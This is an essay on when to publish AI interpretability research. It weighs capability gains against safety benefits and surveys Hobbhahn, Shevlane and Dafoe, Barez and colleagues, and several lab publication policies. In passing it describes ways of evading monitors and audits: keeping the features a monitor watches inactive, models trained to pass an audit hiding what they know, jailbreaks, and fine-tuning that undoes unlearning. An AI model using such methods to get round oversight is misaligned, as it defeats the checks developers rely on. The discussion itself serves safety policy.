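In 2023, some safety researchers proposed deciding how to share each result by weighing how much it would help alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, against how much it would help capabilities. Researchers would publish a result widely if its potential for capabilities is low, and start with a few trusted people if it is high. Concern about H3 was one reason for the proposal, according to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*.

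Under this rule, a basic insight into how networks learn needs the most care, because it could change architectures or training methods. A new probe needs less, and another example of a known kind of circuit needs very little. A tool that helps engineers debug their models also counts as advancing capabilities, even if it suggests no new design.

The proposal warns against relying on a record of harmless papers, because a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. Suppose one paper in a hundred contains a finding that greatly speeds up capabilities. The chance that five papers in a row contain none is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If the rate were one in ten, the chance would still be 59%, so five harmless papers are weak evidence about whether the sixth will be harmless.

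Some researchers think this caution is excessive. They expect a published result to speed up interpretability by a larger proportion than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. This argument is reasonable for results that only interpretability researchers can use, but when any engineer can add a result to a model, the larger number of capabilities researchers becomes a reason for caution.

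The rule also requires people to predict how others will use their work. When Olsson and colleagues blended attention keys to test a theory, they could hardly have foreseen that later large models would apply short convolutions to keys, whether or not the experiment influenced those models. Some supporters of open publication conclude that choosing what to study matters more than deciding what to publish, because a researcher whose result would be too harmful to release should probably have worked on something else.

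### A defender's advantage, with exceptions

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, argues in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that most interpretability work helps safety more than capabilities. He borrows the idea from biosecurity, where making a virus more dangerous in order to study it creates an immediate threat and may not lead to a vaccine. By contrast, better ventilation or a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without giving attackers anything new.

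Hobbhahn argues that interpretability resembles the safer kind of research in several ways. Researchers can use it on existing models without first creating a new capability, and they can use it during training, before anyone deploys the model. A developer who finds something dangerous can switch the model off immediately, whereas someone who wants a better model still has to develop the improvement. He also considers interpretability nearly necessary for alignment but not for capabilities, which engineers can improve by trying changes and keeping those that raise a score.

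The history of architectures supports this last point, since people found attention gates and short convolutions without needing to explain them. The claim about immediate benefits is weaker because it assumes the tool's descriptions are accurate. Natural language autoencoders invent details, and auditing agents equipped with them usually missed a hidden motive. A developer who gets a worrying description has to confirm it before acting, much as an engineer has to test an idea for a better layer.

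Hobbhahn conceded that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage. His example was Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, where a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Someone might use such an analysis to make networks learn faster, but Hobbhahn still thought that publishing it was right. Nanda replied that work on toy models worried him least. Hobbhahn saw danger in cases where people understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why it improved.

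Publication can also weaken a tool that detects problems. Developers might train models against a published test, and future models may learn about it from their training data. Song and colleagues found that training models to pass an audit made the models' remaining knowledge harder to detect without removing it. Researchers could therefore keep some tests private even if they publish the general method.

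### Why software is a poor guide

Many arguments for openness in AI come from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces these arguments in the debate over the language model GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied, as people often do in computer security, that attackers could build their own version and that defenders needed access to prepare.

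Disclosure norms work well in software security because programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Attackers may well have found the flaw themselves, so they learn little from publication. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. People who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which are at least as hard to change. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone relied on people's tendency to identify one another by voice.

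Shevlane and Dafoe propose asking how much a publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. For both groups, the answer depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good defence exists and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. Attackers gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

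Publishing a scientific insight mainly helps experts who could not quite have reached it alone. Publishing code helps people with less skill, and publishing trained weights helps people who cannot afford the training. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, but they don't count publication's wider benefits to science and the economy.

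Interpretability fits the software model better for closed systems than for open ones. If a researcher finds a weakness in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change the model for everyone at once. Nobody can do that with copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Barez and colleagues point out that people running these copies can also remove any filters on inputs or outputs.

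### Two harms that need different precautions

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse. Faster capability progress comes instead from AI developers using an insight for its ordinary purpose. To do so, they need to know the insight and be able to train a large model with it. Keeping existing models closed does not stop them, so any precaution has to limit who learns the insight or delay when they learn it.

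To misuse a read-out tool, by contrast, someone needs access to a particular model that contains hazardous knowledge. Even if everyone has the tool, a developer can prevent this misuse by keeping the model's weights private or by filtering its training data. Withholding a more efficient attention layer would not affect this kind of misuse.

Policies on "dangerous research" can easily lead to the wrong precaution if they don't specify the harm to be prevented. Keeping an architecture secret may still leave hazardous knowledge exposed in a public model, and restricting access to a model does not stop others from using a published idea to build a better model.

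### Inspecting a model for dangerous knowledge

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the same ability to look inside a model could also protect against misuse. Developers find it very difficult to keep dangerous information out of a model or to stop the model from revealing it. They can add filters, but there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's restrictions, and people discover them only by testing. In Amodei's view, developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge it has.

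The studies of unlearning support part of this argument. Probes can detect that a model still distinguishes material it was meant to forget, and Song and colleagues could predict roughly how quickly different models would regain it. But failing to find the knowledge is weak evidence that it is gone, because oracles have missed words that probes could find. None of these studies came close to blocking every jailbreak.

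A developer auditing a model to decide whether to release it may only need to know that it has learned a lot about a restricted subject. An attacker needs the facts themselves, which current verbalisers often get wrong. Developers of closed models also have access that outsiders lack, so for those models verbalisers help defenders much more than attackers.

Companies might also withhold interpretability tools for business reasons. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries whose customers want explanations of decisions. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company withheld a tool for business reasons or out of concern about misuse.

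In their survey, Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". A published account of how a model recognises dangerous requests could help people with access to the model avoid triggering its refusals. Attackers who know which features a monitor watches could try to keep those features inactive. Methods for correcting a model's factual errors can also introduce them, and methods for suppressing bad behaviour can also induce it. Most of these examples involve defeating safeguards or altering a model rather than extracting knowledge from it.

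The survey advises researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when warranted. Anyone who finds a failure in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before publishing. Developers should also combine several independent safeguards, and may test them against attackers who know exactly how they work. Such testing reduces the need for secrecy, because a safeguard that survives it works even when attackers know its design.

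Yet Barez and colleagues reject restrictions on interpretability research itself. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets others replicate results and find hidden failures. Researchers can satisfy both positions by publishing general methods but withholding details of how to defeat a particular model. Satisfying both is harder when the model is open, because a developer's fix reaches only future versions, so warning the developer in advance gives much less protection than it does for software.

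### What organisations and papers do

In May 2026, Anthropic released the training code for its natural language autoencoders, along with finished verbalisers for several open models and an online demonstration that anyone can use. Anthropic says it wants to support further development. Its announcement discusses errors and cost but not misuse.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the finished verbalisers matter most to people who could not afford to train their own, since training requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. The demonstration also helps people who can't run the code. Other teams routinely release similar material. For example, Zhang and Wang (2026) published their code and a large collection of sparse autoencoders trained on three language models with *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

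Some organisations have policies for withholding work. In its publication policy, Apollo Research (2023) says that bad actors might exploit its findings on dangerous capabilities, and that fundamental insights might speed up AI without making it proportionally safer. The company assesses each project's safety implications at every stage and decides how widely to share the work, from a small internal group to the general public. In unclear cases it errs on the side of caution, because publication is nearly impossible to reverse. In a recruitment post, the company also mentioned a new approach to interpretability that it was not yet discussing publicly because of "potential infohazard concerns".

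The AI safety company Conjecture adopted a policy of marking every internal project as secret, private or public. It was mainly worried that alignment research can speed up progress by leading to ideas for more capable systems. Such policies show that some organisations take the risk seriously, but it is hard to tell whether they work because outsiders cannot count the withheld findings or check whether another laboratory soon made the same discovery.

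*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes sparse autoencoder features in words, warns that better access to these features' meanings may help people manipulate a model's representations more precisely. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a similar warning about locating the functions of attention heads. To reduce the risk, it reports aggregate results from simple tasks and releases no harmful prompts.

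*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) argues that its method adds little danger, because it needs white-box access and so enables no new attacks on closed models, and because there are already simpler ways to edit or retrain an open model's weights. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) presents an interpretability agent that needs no training, and answers the question about harm with "No significant societal impact". *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) warns that insight into a model's internals may expose private information from its training data, which is the closest of these examples to the extraction of hidden knowledge.

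The forms that authors fill in may also shape what they discuss. The checklist in *Retrieval is Enough* asks authors to consider malicious uses and harm from incorrect results. But it says that those who invent a general method for training networks need not mention that it could help people produce deepfakes faster. Authors can therefore fully answer the question about harms without considering whether their work speeds up AI as a whole.

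### A finding that improves recall

Suppose a researcher intervenes on a trained model and finds a small change that improves recall, like the short convolution inside Mamba. The discovery helps people understand how models use context, but its most direct use is building better models. Under the case-by-case rule, that is a reason to show it to a few trusted people before publishing it.

The harm that publishing a design change could do depends on how soon developers would have found it anyway. If the change saves a quarter of the training tokens and developers would have discovered it a year later, publication gives them that saving for one extra year. Canon layers saved about that share of tokens, although only on one benchmark. Developers also have strong methods for finding such changes themselves, including automated search and large comparisons of variants.

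Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may discover something independently, but they warn researchers not to justify publishing it on the grounds that another group soon will. Every group could use that excuse, so each should ask what it would want the whole field to do. For an architecture, independent discovery is hard to separate from publication by another group, because the likely discoverers are AI developers. Even if every interpretability researcher stayed silent, though, developers would continue to test variants.

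Publishing an ordinary finding of this kind seems justified. Secrecy would probably cause only a short delay, and it could hide weaknesses as well as improvements. Research on recall, for example, also produced tests that showed how badly some linear models retrieve facts, which their average scores had concealed. The case for restricting circulation would be much stronger if the finding promised a far larger saving and could otherwise have been discovered only through expensive full-size experiments.

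### A tool that reads hidden facts

Suppose a team builds a tool that recovers facts from a model's activations more reliably than current verbalisers do. For closed models, it would mainly help the developer, who could look for hazardous knowledge before release. For open models, anyone with suitable hardware could use it, so the risk of publishing it depends on what it adds to the methods they already have.

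At present, publishing a read-out tool would probably add little to what people can already extract from open models. Ordinary fine-tuning can undo most of the effect of unlearning, and in the secret-keeping experiments, prompting often revealed more than internal tools did. Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles have given AI agents no clear advantage in investigating other models. Someone able to run a complicated read-out tool can usually retrain an open model too, so few people would need the tool.

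The team could check this before release by measuring

added recovery = facts recovered with the tool − facts recovered with the best other method

Suppose prompting and retraining recover 60 of 100 test facts, and adding the tool raises the total to 62. The tool's value for auditing probably outweighs the risk from those two extra facts. If the total rose to 85, a public release would need much more caution. The team would have to run this test on knowledge that the model does not readily state, because average results on easy facts could hide the cases where the tool matters most.

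Even then, the team could publish the method and withhold some parts. A probe trained to recognise correct hazardous answers would be riskier to release than the general procedure for training probes, because the probe would help someone choose between candidate answers. A finished tool for reading a model's internal states is also less dangerous if developers filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data than if the model learned the material and then went through unlearning.
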